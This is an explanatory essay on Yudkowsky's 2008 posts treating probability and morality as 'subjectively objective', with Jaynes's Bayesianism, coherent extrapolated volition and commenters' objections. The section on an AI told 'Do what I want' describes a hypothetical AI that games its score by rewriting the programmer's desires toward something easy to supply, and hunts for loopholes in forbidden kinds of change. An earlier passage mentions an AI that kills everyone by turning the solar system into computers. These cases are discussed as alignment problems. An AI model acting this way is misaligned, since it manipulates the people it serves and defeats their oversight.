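# Yudkowsky's "Probability is Subjectively Objective" and morality as a fixed computation

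## Before July 2008: Jaynes on probability and Yudkowsky's plans for a friendly AI

In July 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published the essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues in it that probabilities exist only in minds, but that nobody can change them by wishing. Over the next four weeks he made a parallel argument about morality. He argued that the word "right" names a fixed computation that human brains carry out but that is not about human brains. The essay belongs to a series on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

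Yudkowsky tried to explain how both probability and morality can be in the mind and still be objective. Before he took up that question, he had adopted a theory of probability, largely from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and had spent several years trying to say what goals a very capable AI ought to have.

### Priors and conditional probability

Bayesians treat a probability as a reasoner's degree of belief, which the reasoner revises using Bayes' theorem when new evidence comes in. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

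Yudkowsky worked through an example in his March 2008 post *Probability is in the Mind*. Someone draws two cards at random from a pack of four: the ace and two of hearts, and the ace and two of spades. Six pairs are possible and only one is a pair of aces, so your prior for two aces is 1/6. You ask, "Are you holding at least one ace?" and hear "yes". That rules out the pair of twos and leaves five pairs, so the probability of two aces rises to 1/5. If you had instead asked about the ace of spades and heard "yes", only three pairs would remain, and the probability would be 1/3.

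Both results are conditional probabilities. The notation P(B|A) means "the probability of B given A", and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, gives the usual definition:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where P(A) is not zero.

This is 1/6 divided by 5/6 for the first question and 1/6 divided by 1/2 for the second. Bayes' theorem follows from the definition. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

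The probabilities 1/5 and 1/3 describe what you know about the cards, and they differ because you learned different things from the answers to the two questions. They would conflict only if they were properties of the cards themselves. They can seem to conflict because anyone holding at least one ace must hold the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, and learning either fact would give you 1/3.

According to Yudkowsky, Jaynes advised people to always write P(A|I) instead of P(A), where I stands for the reasoner's background information. In the card game, I includes the make-up of the pack and the fact that the dealer drew at random. Two people who leave I out can easily use different background information without noticing, and then mistake the mismatch for a paradox.

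### Jaynes between two schools

Jaynes disagreed with two groups. Most statisticians of his day treated probability as a property of the world, either the frequency with which a result turns up over many repetitions or an object's physical tendency to produce it. The "personalistic" school, whose leading figure was the statistician L. J. Savage, agreed with Jaynes that probabilities are degrees of belief, but allowed any coherent prior.

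Coherence limits which probabilities a person can hold, but it leaves a great deal open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who assigns a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30. They should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so they lose $5 whatever happens. But as Weisberg points out, someone who is certain that a coin will land heads, and can give no reason for it, is still coherent as long as they give tails a probability of zero. A coherent prior can even lead a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, to become less confident that the next one will be black.

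Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, found this too permissive. He wrote that personalistic probability belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics. He wanted "a middle ground" that would give exactly one prior for each state of knowledge. He began from the requirement that if we have the same prior information in two problems, we should assign the same prior probabilities in both, which he thought nobody could dispute.

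Yudkowsky wrote that Jaynes, "if I recall correctly", once called himself a "subjective-objective" Bayesian. Jaynes did use both words in his 1968 paper. He called a prior "subjective" because it describes a state of knowledge, which no experiment could measure, but he also required it to be "objective", meaning "independent of the personality of the user". He kept both senses in his textbook, *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1995). There, a probability describes the state of knowledge of an imaginary reasoning robot, or of "anyone else who is given the same information" and follows the same rules, and hopes and fears about the outcome are excluded from the calculation.

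The requirement can produce numerical probabilities. If exactly one of n possibilities is true and your information favours none of them, swapping the labels on the first two gives you a new problem about which you have the same information. Each label must therefore keep its probability. But the possibility that was number one is now number two, and renaming it cannot have changed its probability, so the first two probabilities must be equal. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, and since the total is 1, each possibility gets 1/n. Jaynes, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, called this the principle of indifference.

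Yudkowsky's March post applies this way of thinking to a coin. You know that the coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. You flip it and cover it with your hand. A frequentist, for whom probabilities are long-run frequencies, says that the probability of heads can't be 0.5, because a biased coin doesn't come up heads half the time in the long run. A Bayesian says that it is 0.5, because the coin has already landed one way or the other and nothing you know favours heads over tails.

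The Bayesian still uses the information that the coin is biased, because it affects the prediction for the second flip. Suppose that biased coins come in two kinds, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that you have no reason to expect one kind over the other. The probability of heads on the first flip is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. The probability of two heads in a row is ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34. After seeing one head, you should therefore give the next a probability of 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, whereas with a coin you knew to be fair you would stay at 0.5.

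Yudkowsky thinks the frequentist view fails even when the experiment can be repeated. In his example, a coin-flipping machine produces heads half the time, but a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics can watch the machine and predict each flip with 90% accuracy. He denies that the flip then has a "real" probability, because you and the robot have different partial information.

Jaynes used the name "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating a feature of one's own mind as a property of the outside world. People may take the products of their imagination for real things, as when they imagine a god who controls the weather, or they may take their own ignorance for a real indeterminacy in nature. As a student, Jaynes had heard physicists argue that because we cannot tell two particles apart, the particles behave differently than if we could. Later he met statisticians who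 spoke of randomness as if it were a property like mass. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) recalls that this kind of reasoning bothered him for some forty years before he saw, in late 1987, that it was always the same error.

Jaynes thought that the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics was an example of the second form, but most writers, according to Weisberg, accept that the chance of a uranium atom decaying in the next ten minutes is a physical fact independent of anyone's knowledge. The case of the coin does not depend on that dispute, because even if some chances are physical, you still need a number for what you know about the coin under your hand.

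Jaynes's claim that the same information fixes a single prior is more open to objection. He conceded that some information is too vague to use. If we hear that a man named Jones was "very pleased" at the suggestion that some quantity exceeds 100, we have learned something, but no method turns it into a number. Continuous quantities raise a different problem. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 2 metres. Spreading belief evenly over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is shorter than 1 metre, but spreading it evenly over areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, gives the same squares a probability of 1/4. Jaynes's remedy was to look for changes of description that leave the problem essentially the same, and to require a prior consistent with them. He claimed success for a certain class of problems, not for all.

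Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, raise a more basic objection. They think that nobody has explained what "same background information" means without begging the question, and that two equally rational people need not assign the same probability. This matters little for cards and coins, where a sentence or two can state all the relevant information, but much more when two scientists with different careers behind them interpret the same data.

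### Where an AI's goals should come from

Yudkowsky had already applied the idea of the mind projection fallacy to more than probability. The day before his post on the coin, he used it to discuss a stock science-fiction picture of an alien monster carrying off a girl in a torn dress. He suggested that the artist had mistaken the girl's attractiveness for a property of the girl, when it exists in the mind of an observer and an alien would probably not see it. If attractiveness depends on the observer in this way, goodness might too.

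This was a practical matter for Yudkowsky. He wrote for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that hoped people would build AI far more capable than humans and that it would turn out well. The builders of such an AI have to give it goals, so they need some idea of what would make those goals the right ones.

As a young man, Yudkowsky expected to find an external morality that held regardless of what humans wanted, and he felt bound to obey it. If any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and follow such a morality, an AI's builders could leave the choice of goals to the machine. He later gave up this belief, but he still wanted an account of morality on which the programmers could be wrong. The obvious alternative, moral relativism, holds that moral claims are true only relative to a person's or group's standards, none of which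 is correct independently of all standards. A relativist programmer who asks which goals are right can therefore answer only by their own standards or someone else's.

That wish is plain in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design document. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, and they disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, without needing a programmer to give it the answer in advance.

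Yudkowsky also allowed for disagreements that go deeper than the facts. As people grow up, they choose between moralities using further standards, such as consistency and freedom from obvious bias. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI could do the same, and would act rightly "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". He was describing an ideal, before any engineering compromises, but it makes sense only if "Friendly" means something other than "what the programmers say is Friendly".

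Yudkowsky's standard for friendliness came from people's own judgements. He pointed to the stock horror story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The story works because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that this is unfriendly. People make such judgements with complicated machinery in their heads, and he hoped that an AI could come to understand that machinery in full.

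Three years later he had a more definite proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with a man, Fred, and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gives him box A and sees no problem has not really helped him, since he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. Fred decided on box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

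What Fred wants depends entirely on Fred, but he can be mistaken about which box he wants. Jaynes had claimed nearly the same combination for probability.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI's first task should be to work out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and act on it. He defined this, in what he called "poetic terms", as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are, not only on how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10%. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone into one particular future. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt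 should fail "visibly and safely".

Yudkowsky saw that people could badly abuse the idea. A politician who claims to serve Fred's true volition while Fred protests deserves no trust. Between human beings, Yudkowsky wrote, Fred's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are too bad at this sort of extrapolation and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thought a powerful AI called for different precautions, because a machine that only obeyed could kill someone by carrying out that person's wish.

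The diamond example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because Fred can open the box and see that he was wrong. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would probably end up writing different AIs. No observation like opening the box would show which of them got the moral questions right, and anyone who says one of them did needs an account of what "right" means.

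## July 2008: the argument about probability

Probability raises the same puzzle as Fred's volition, but in a simpler form. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, published on 14 July 2008, Yudkowsky asks, "How can something be in the mind, yet still be objective?" Most of his answer depends on distinguishing a thought from what it is about.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky suspects that people who confidently use the words "subjective" and "objective" would have trouble defining them. He offers a test that he says captures only part of their meaning. Something is subjective if you can change it by thinking differently, and objective if nothing you do strictly inside your head can change it.

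Arithmetic is objective by this test. Suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor in your calculator, and the screen shows 6 when you enter 2 + 3. You may come to believe that 2 + 3 = 6, but if you put two apples on a table and then three more, you will still see five. Likewise, if a cosmic ray hits a neuron in your brain and makes you think that 2 + 3 = 7, you will expect seven apples and be surprised to see five.

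Some things that plainly depend on minds also pass the test. Commenters on the post brought up the dollar, which would be worthless if everybody stopped believing in it. But if only one person stopped, petrol stations would still sell coffee for about $1.50, so the value of a dollar is objective in Yudkowsky's sense for any single person.

Every calculation takes place in some brain or machine, but it need not be about that brain or machine. Yudkowsky compares an ordinary calculator with an imaginary one that, when you press "2 + 3", computes what it will itself display. The ordinary calculator has one correct answer, 5. For the imaginary one any answer is correct, because if it displays 42, then 42 is what it displays. (Built in the most straightforward way, it would display nothing. It would simulate itself simulating itself until it ran out of memory.)

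Yudkowsky calls this the difference between the quotation and the referent, meaning a thought and what it is about. Changing a thought may or may not change what it is about. The sum of 2 and 3, for example, stays the same whatever you think it is.

### The lottery buyer

If you assign a probability of 1/2 to a covered coin showing heads, a friend who barely glimpsed it might say 0.6. Yudkowsky asks whether you can choose any probability you like if probability is a state of your own mind.

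If you hold one of a hundred million tickets sold in a lottery, you might give it a one in a hundred million probability of winning. You could refuse to raise that number because, by your present beliefs, raising it would make your forecasts worse and your bets more foolish. Yudkowsky calls a mind reflectively coherent if it would leave its own probabilities alone for this reason. But he then imagines a buyer whose prior gives the same ticket a probability of 0.9, and who would refuse to lower that number for the same reason.

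Yudkowsky mentions log scores here but works out no figures, and the sums are short. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and confident mistakes push it far below that. If you believe the ticket will win with probability p, and you report a probability of q, the score you expect is

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

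Putting in the two priors gives these expected scores:

| | Reporting 10⁻⁸ | Reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| You, who believe 10⁻⁸ | −0.0000002 | −2.3 |
| The buyer, who believes 0.9 | −16.6 | −0.33 |

You both expect to do best by reporting what you already believe. This holds for any belief p, because the slope of the expected score as the reported probability q varies is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, and the score is highest there. Your expected score of −0.0000002 beats the buyer's −0.33 only because you are more certain, so the difference doesn't help your case. Someone who was certain of winning would expect a perfect 0.

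Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent suggests buying the ticket to see. Yudkowsky replies that the ticket will win or lose, and neither result will show that a particular probability was exactly right. When the opponent starts to suggest a hundred repetitions, Yudkowsky changes the example to the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi. There is only one such digit, so it has no series of trials of its own in which to count successes. No chance process produces it either, because the definition of pi determines every digit. But in 2008 Yudkowsky believed that nobody knew the digit, and a person who refused to assign it a probability might pass up an excellent bet, such as risking $1 to win $1,000 if the digit is not 4. With a probability of 1/10 for each digit, that bet has an expected profit of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $1, or $899.90.

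The bet would have paid, because the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi is 5. Yee and Kondo's *Round 2... 10 Trillion Digits of Pi* describes the computation, which took 371 days on Kondo's desktop computer, including about 180 days lost to hardware failures. They finished checking it on 16 October 2011. The digit was already 5 in 2008, so the computation changed only what people knew about it.

Even this result doesn't show that 1/10 was the correct probability in 2008. Someone who had given 5 a probability of 0.99 for no reason would have scored better. Yudkowsky accepts that some priors are better than yours in this sense, but says you can't tell in advance which ones.

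The usual rules of probability, however, require a probability of 1 for anything that follows logically from what you already accept, and every digit of pi follows from pi's definition. A reasoner who assigns a probability of 1/10 to each possible value of an unknown digit therefore breaks the rules, strictly speaking. The bet is still a good one, so the rules probably need loosening for reasoners with limited computing power.

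### Two ways of looking at a probability

One way to end the quarrel with the lottery buyer is to say that you never disagreed. W stands for "the ticket wins", Q1 for your prior information and Q2 for the buyer's. Yudkowsky uses Q where Jaynes wrote I, and lets it stand for the whole prior. You say that P(W|Q1) = 10⁻⁸, the buyer says that P(W|Q2) = 0.9, and both statements can be true.

Yudkowsky grants that you could check the buyer's working and agree that, given his strange prior, 0.9 is the right result. But you still wouldn't agree that the ticket will probably win. You would say "Good luck with that" and expect him to lose.

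His explanation is that when you work out the odds, you are thinking about lottery balls, not about brains or what people with other priors would say. Your prior determines which calculation you carry out, but the calculation isn't about your prior, just as 2 + 3 isn't about the circuits of the calculator that adds them. You could calculate something else, such as what you wish the probability were, but the answer wouldn't be the probability.

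You can't escape your prior by asking how likely Q1 itself is to be true, because you would need another prior to answer. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no such thing as a probability that isn't in any mind".

Yudkowsky can therefore look at a probability in two ways. You can study it as a process in a brain, and find that other possible minds with other priors would reach other answers, and that each would feel unable to change its answer at will. You should expect that feeling, because nothing in the calculation represents the person's wishes. Or you can think about the lottery itself, and conclude that most possible priors are probably wrong and that wishing doesn't affect who wins.

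Yudkowsky thinks the feeling of objectivity is "explained, not explained away" by the brain process behind it. He calls probability "subjectively objective" because it exists in your mind, but from your own perspective you can't change it by thinking differently.

The position also has to allow for mistakes about probability. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a related view of chance, and a commenter there raised a problem with it. People sometimes admit that they thought a probability was low when it was actually high, because they had ignored the evidence. If a probability is only a degree of belief, that admission contradicts itself.

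Yudkowsky's post answers this by suggesting that we could treat probability as an ideal calculation that a brain tries to approximate, much as a faulty calculator approximates arithmetic. On this view, someone who ignored evidence did the calculation badly. But which calculation a person regards as ideal still depends on their prior, and the lottery buyer has done his own calculation correctly.

### Objective, or only apparently objective?

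The argument passes Yudkowsky's own test, because neither you nor the buyer can improve a ticket by thinking about it. But Jaynes held the stronger view that a given state of information makes one prior correct. Yudkowsky reports that view, then says that for any prior, some possible mind has it, and that you can judge those minds only by using your own.

But the buyer can repeat every step of the argument. He too is thinking about lottery balls, can wish you luck, and would bet according to his own probability if he cared only about being right. If the argument proved that the probability really is 10⁻⁸, it would prove equally well that it is 0.9. So I think it explains why a probability seems objective to the person who holds it, and shows that this impression need not be an error. It doesn't establish which person is right.

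Yudkowsky writes that the probability "really is 10^-8, not 0.9". He can only judge from his own prior, so it is unfair to demand a verdict that rests on none. But the buyer has no reason to accept his claim. A commenter on *Probability is Subjectively Objective* felt that the post confronted a difficult problem directly and always seemed about to solve it, "but I never saw a solution". The complaint is fair about how to choose between priors, but less fair about the question Yudkowsky had asked, which was how something can be in the mind when wishing can't change it.

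The principle of indifference, which Jaynes adopted, gives a reason to prefer your number, because nothing the buyer knows distinguishes his ticket from the rest. If he gave every ticket a probability of 0.9, the probabilities would add up to 90 million instead of 1, so to give his own ticket 0.9 he has to treat it as special without any information that makes it so. However, he can reject the principle and remain coherent.

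Some philosophers also doubt that indifference leads to probabilities. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2006) argues that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. On his view, a person who knows nothing about which of three things will happen should have the same degree of belief in "the first" as in "the first or the second". Probabilities can't be equal in this way unless the second has probability zero. This matters little in the lottery, where you know how many tickets there are and how the draw works, but it makes it harder to claim that every state of information fixes one prior.

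Yudkowsky writes that you can check your calculations against reality, but you interpret the results with your prior. People with different priors can therefore draw different conclusions from the same experience. Suppose two buyers both start with a 0.9 probability of winning, and each then loses a hundred draws. One was unsure how often tickets win, and held his opinion about as firmly as if he had already seen nine wins and one loss. His probability of winning the next draw falls to 9/110, or about 8%. The other was certain that every draw gives him a 0.9 chance regardless of the rest. He had given a hundred straight losses a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he still expects to win the next draw.

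The same difficulty applies to a commenter's proposal to build several AIs with different priors, release them into the universe and see which does best. The experiment would show which prior had done best so far, but to conclude that it will keep doing best, you need a prior under which the future resembles the past.

Schwarz (2025) faces this problem in *De Finetti's Gambit*, with a view much like Yudkowsky's. He develops the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's idea that talk of objective chance reflects a symmetry in our beliefs. If you think the order of heads and tails in a series of flips doesn't affect how likely the series is, your beliefs have the same mathematical form as beliefs about a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Schwarz shows that a person with such beliefs can consistently deny that the chances would change if our beliefs did.

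Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data but whose beliefs have very different symmetries. One writes in a textbook that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other writes 42 years. Each thinks the other is wrong, and Schwarz wants to say that the second scientist is objectively wrong. Bayesians usually reply that different priors tend to converge as the evidence comes in. That works for most priors, and Schwarz suggests calling the remaining, very strange ones irrational, on the grounds that objective criteria select a correct prior or set of priors. This is close to what Jaynes wanted, but Yudkowsky's post contains no such criteria.

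### Chance in physics

Yudkowsky's claim that every probability is in some mind faces a separate objection from physics. Wuthrich (2010) states its general form: if the world is indeterministic, a complete theory of how it changes over time has to include probabilities, and these are objective because they are in the world. A commenter on the 2008 post suggested that quantum mechanics provides such probabilities.

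Other commenters replied by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation, in which the wave function, which describes the state of a quantum system, evolves deterministically and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Probability enters only because each copy of the observer sees a single branch. Yudkowsky favours many-worlds, but in the post he tells readers to set it aside and pretend the lottery has only one outcome.

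The reply may not go far enough. Another commenter compared the digit of pi with a beam-splitter, a device that gives a photon two possible paths. If you put a detector on one path and guess whether it will click, you will be right half the time, however much physics you know. If you guess the digit of pi by rolling a ten-sided die, you will be right one time in ten, but if you run the right program you will almost always be right. In many-worlds terms, half of your copies guess the photon's path correctly whatever method they use. The one-in-ten chance comes from your ignorance, but the one-half chance seems to come from the apparatus.

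In the discussion of *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, one of its writers answers that Hugh Everett, who devised the many-worlds theory, did not think the theory contained probabilities. It contains a measure over branches, and turning that measure into expectations takes a further principle about how a rational person should think. The same writer accepts that chance is a basic feature of the world in some rival theories, where the wave function collapses at random, and that nobody should rule those theories out. A critic adds that finding probability in the mind is not evidence that it isn't also in the world.

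That criticism seems right, and it counts against Yudkowsky's statement that no probability exists outside a mind. His account of the lottery doesn't depend on that statement, since it requires only that people have degrees of belief about something they can't change by wishing.

Physical chances would not settle the argument with the buyer either. As Schwarz points out, a coin biased towards heads can land tails on every flip, so no series of results logically determines the chance. You would still need a prior to judge which chances are likely, and the buyer could have a different one.

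## July and August 2008: morality as a fixed computation

Two weeks after his essay on probability, Yudkowsky made the parallel argument about morality in *The Meaning of Right*, published on 29 July 2008. He claims moral judgments are subjectively objective, like probabilities, because you can't change what is right by wishing. He also calls them "subjunctively objective", like the truths of arithmetic, because what is right stays the same when you imagine a world where people believe otherwise.

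Four days earlier he had explained that term in *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. Suppose neutrinos hit your brain and made you believe that 2 + 3 = 6. Today you say that 2 + 3 would still be 5. The sceptic points out that you worked this out with your present, undamaged brain, so of course you got 5. If the neutrinos had hit you, you would insist just as firmly that the answer is 6 whatever anyone thinks. The sceptic concludes that a fact independent of what anyone thinks is an illusion.

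Yudkowsky accepts all of this argument except its conclusion. You can only imagine other worlds with your present brain, but "Not every question my brain asks is about my brain". He compares the brain to a psychiatrist who would call a defendant insane if the defence were paying. If the judge pays instead and the psychiatrist answers honestly, the opinion is real evidence about the defendant. In the same way, a brain that would get 2 + 3 wrong in a neutrino storm still gives good evidence about the sum the rest of the time.

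### Rightness as something a brain computes

To explain what kind of property rightness is, Yudkowsky imagines a brain that automatically sorts groups of objects by the remainder they leave when divided by 5. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2, so this brain would sort them with groups of two. Someone with such a brain might have five words for the five kinds of group and no idea how to count. They would commit the mind projection fallacy if they thought the remainder was an extra physical attribute, like an electric charge. But they would be correct to say that seventeen objects belong with two objects and not with three, and anyone could check this.

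Yudkowsky thinks "right" also names the result of a calculation, but a far larger one. He begins with a simple machine that plans how to save children. In his example, a train is heading for a child, and pressing a button will pull a string that flips a switch and stops the train. The machine searches forward from its available actions and backward from the outcomes in which the child lives, and it has a plan when the two searches meet. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". For a human, it stands for a huge set of questions about whether people survived, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. Nobody can write the whole calculation down, because it is too large and people can't inspect their own brains.

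The calculation also includes the arguments that would change a person's values. Yudkowsky's usual example is slavery, which people once accepted and later concluded had always been wrong. He regards his present values as approximating the ones he would hold after hearing all the arguments, as far as those values are coherent.

This gives moral thinking a starting point. Earlier that month, in *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalled spending years believing that he knew nothing at all about morality. He had come to think this belief was inconsistent, because a person with no idea what is right or how to find out can't say how "right" differs from a nonsense word. Even a scientist who changes their mind about what counts as evidence does so because their brain already responds to some arguments and not to others.

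You can start from your intuitions and still reject some of them. If someone says interracial marriage disgusts them, Yudkowsky replies that they have only reported an intuition. An ordinary moral argument, such as that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, may lead them to reject that intuition by their own standards.

### The pill

In programming terms, Yudkowsky says that "right" is a one-place function, Right(act), which always applies the same fixed standard. A two-place function, Right(person, act), would look up the standards of the person named and apply those to the act.

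Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. The two-place function would take your new desires into account and might count killing as right. The one-place function would still depend on whether anyone died and whether people are happy, so killing would still be wrong. You might kill anyway, but Yudkowsky says something other than morality would then be controlling your actions.

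After taking the pill, though, you could use the same argument in reverse, just as the victim of the neutrinos would insist on 6. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* pointed out that a psychopath who enjoys killing could use it too. Another asked why we should choose "Morality_8472" over "Morality_11283". Yudkowsky replied that the word "should" already depends on some standard. That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the same problem as the lottery buyer did. The pill example shows what you mean by "right" and that this meaning doesn't change with your desires, but it gives you no further reason to think that your standard is better than the psychopath's.

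Yudkowsky believes that 2 + 3 = 5 is more than a fact about brains, partly because counting sheep, counting rocks and using a calculator all give the same result. This gives arithmetic an advantage, but in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (12 August) he tried to extend the argument to morality. You can work out by thought alone that a rectangle of 19 by 103 pebbles contains 1,957. Someone else who does the calculation will probably agree, and if one of you gets 1,959, you can call it an error and not just a different result. Likewise, people can think about a moral question separately and reach the same answer, or look back on their own earlier judgments as mistakes.

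But a commenter noticed a gap in the comparison. If 90% of your calculators showed that 19 × 103 is 1,967, you could still check by counting pebbles. With a moral question, the only calculators are you and other people, and if all of you share a fault, you have no independent way to discover it. Moral judgments can still be subjunctively objective, but they lack the check that makes the objectivity of arithmetic convincing.

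### Moore's question and other minds

Anyone who tries to say what "right" stands for has to deal with an argument that the philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903. Whatever property someone offers as the definition of "good", you can still ask whether things with that property are good. Because the question seems open, Moore concluded that "good" can't mean the same as the proposed definition.

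Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" are two pointers to one calculation. If you could write out in full what each stands for, you would be asking whether A is A. The question seems open only because nobody can. He thinks this also explains why it is so hard to say why happiness is good. Happiness is already part of the calculation, so the question is more like "Why does 4 = 4?" than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?"

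This explains well why the question would seem open even if he were correct. But it assumes that two people who use the word "right" are pointing to the same calculation. A commenter objected that another person's "right" points to that person's own calculation, which may be different.

Yudkowsky hopes that humans mostly share the same moral computation, because they share an evolved psychology. If three people find a pie and argue about how to share it, all of them will think of dividing it equally. But he concedes that no argument would move every possible mind. A machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe would not respond to a moral argument, and a psychopath who demands the whole pie might not either. Yudkowsky would still say that a third each is fair, because what is fair doesn't depend on what everyone involved thinks is fair.

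The concession is smaller than it looks because, as another commenter observed, for any objective fact there is presumably a possible mind that could never accept it. But a mind that rejected 2 + 3 = 5 would at least miscount objects, whereas the paperclip machine could predict everything correctly and still not care.

### An AI that does what you want

The difference between a set standard and a person's current desires has practical consequences for anyone building an AI. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, published on 8 August, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who gives an AI the principle "Do what I want". The AI scores possible states of the world as follows:

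| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. The AI can earn 20 points by producing 20 of X, but it can earn 60 by altering the programmer to strongly want Y and then producing 30 of Y. Y could be something as easy to supply as iron atoms, and Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI would destroy the world.

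Yudkowsky doesn't think small corrections would help. Suppose the AI ignores the strength of a wish and scores 1 if the programmer gets what they want and 0 otherwise. If the programmer wants X, and the AI has a 90% chance of obtaining X and a 99.9% chance of obtaining Y, its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the programmer alone and 0.999 if it makes them want Y instead. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer in any way would also stop it from talking to them, since conversation changes people. If you forbid only certain kinds of change, a very capable AI will look for the kinds you forgot to forbid.

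The AI is judged by whether it satisfies the programmer's wishes, but it can change those wishes. It therefore resembles a calculator that computes what it will display, for which any answer is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like an ordinary calculator. We ask how to keep our friends from getting hurt, and nobody would be pleased to hear that a machine will make us strongly want something that is easy to provide.

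A commenter doubted this, because people take up ascetic philosophies to want less, and many would accept a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone else replied that these people are changing how they pursue their values, not the values themselves. That seems right about the juice, because people who take that pill already care about health and pleasure. The pill that makes you want to kill doesn't serve values they already have in this way.

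Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had overlooked an easy fix, which was to define human values by what happened before the AI started running. In the example, the AI would then score every outcome by the programmer's original wish for X. Twenty of X would be worth 20 points and 30 of Y would be worth nothing, whatever the programmer later came to want, so the AI would gain nothing by changing the programmer's mind. The fix also handles a case from the same discussion, in which someone reprogrammes all of humanity to like murder. An AI that used people's earlier wishes would not start creating more people to be murdered.

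So Yudkowsky was too quick to say that nobody could patch this fault. The repair resembles his own theory, since it replaces a moving standard with a fixed one. But it is hard to choose the right standard. If the AI uses the wishes that people actually had, it also preserves their mistakes. Fred would get box A and no diamond, and an AI built in 1800 might have protected slavery. If the score keeps rising with the amount of X, the AI also has a reason to turn everything into X, including things the programmer cares about but forgot to mention.

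You could instead hold fixed what the programmer would have wanted after learning more. That would avoid preserving the mistakes, but you would have to decide which changes count as learning and which as tampering.

### The exchange with Toby Ord

In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, the philosopher Toby Ord had summarized Yudkowsky's whole position in almost this way. He suggested that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed, that is, if I had all the relevant facts and access to the best philosophical arguments. For judgments about other people, he added that when Ann judges that Bob should do something, she is judging that she would want him to do it if she were fully informed.

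The summary is attractive because it allows Ann to be mistaken and other people to argue with her. Ord also noted the drawback that Ann could correctly judge that Bob should do something while Carol correctly judges that he shouldn't.

Yudkowsky wrote his 8 August post largely to explain why he rejected this. In his view, "I should do X" means that X answers a question like "What will save my people?" or "How can we all have more fun?", with a thousand other concerns included. Ord's version depends instead on what a person would attempt. The standard therefore changes with the person's desires again, because if you have taken the pill and no fact or argument would talk you out of killing, it seems to follow that you should kill.

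Ord replied that he was glad to hear it, since he thought the position in his summary was false. But he asked where the fixed question comes from. He wrote Q_P for the question that belongs to a person P, and asked whether Q_P was just what P would want after hearing all the best arguments. He also asked whether, if P's preferences change, P meant something different by "should" before the change or was wrong at one of the two times.

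Yudkowsky distinguished several questions that Ord might be asking. Human evolution and the history of ideas that shaped P caused Q_P. An AI could learn Q_P by examining P's brain. P can justify a guess about what is good only by appealing to Q_P itself. Yudkowsky defined Q_P as an initial state that includes rules for how it changes, and wrote EV_Q_P for the extrapolated volition worked out from it. When P changes in a way that Q_P or EV_Q_P provides for, P makes moral progress. When an AI rewrites P's brain against P's will, it harms P, and something other than "should" then directs P's actions.

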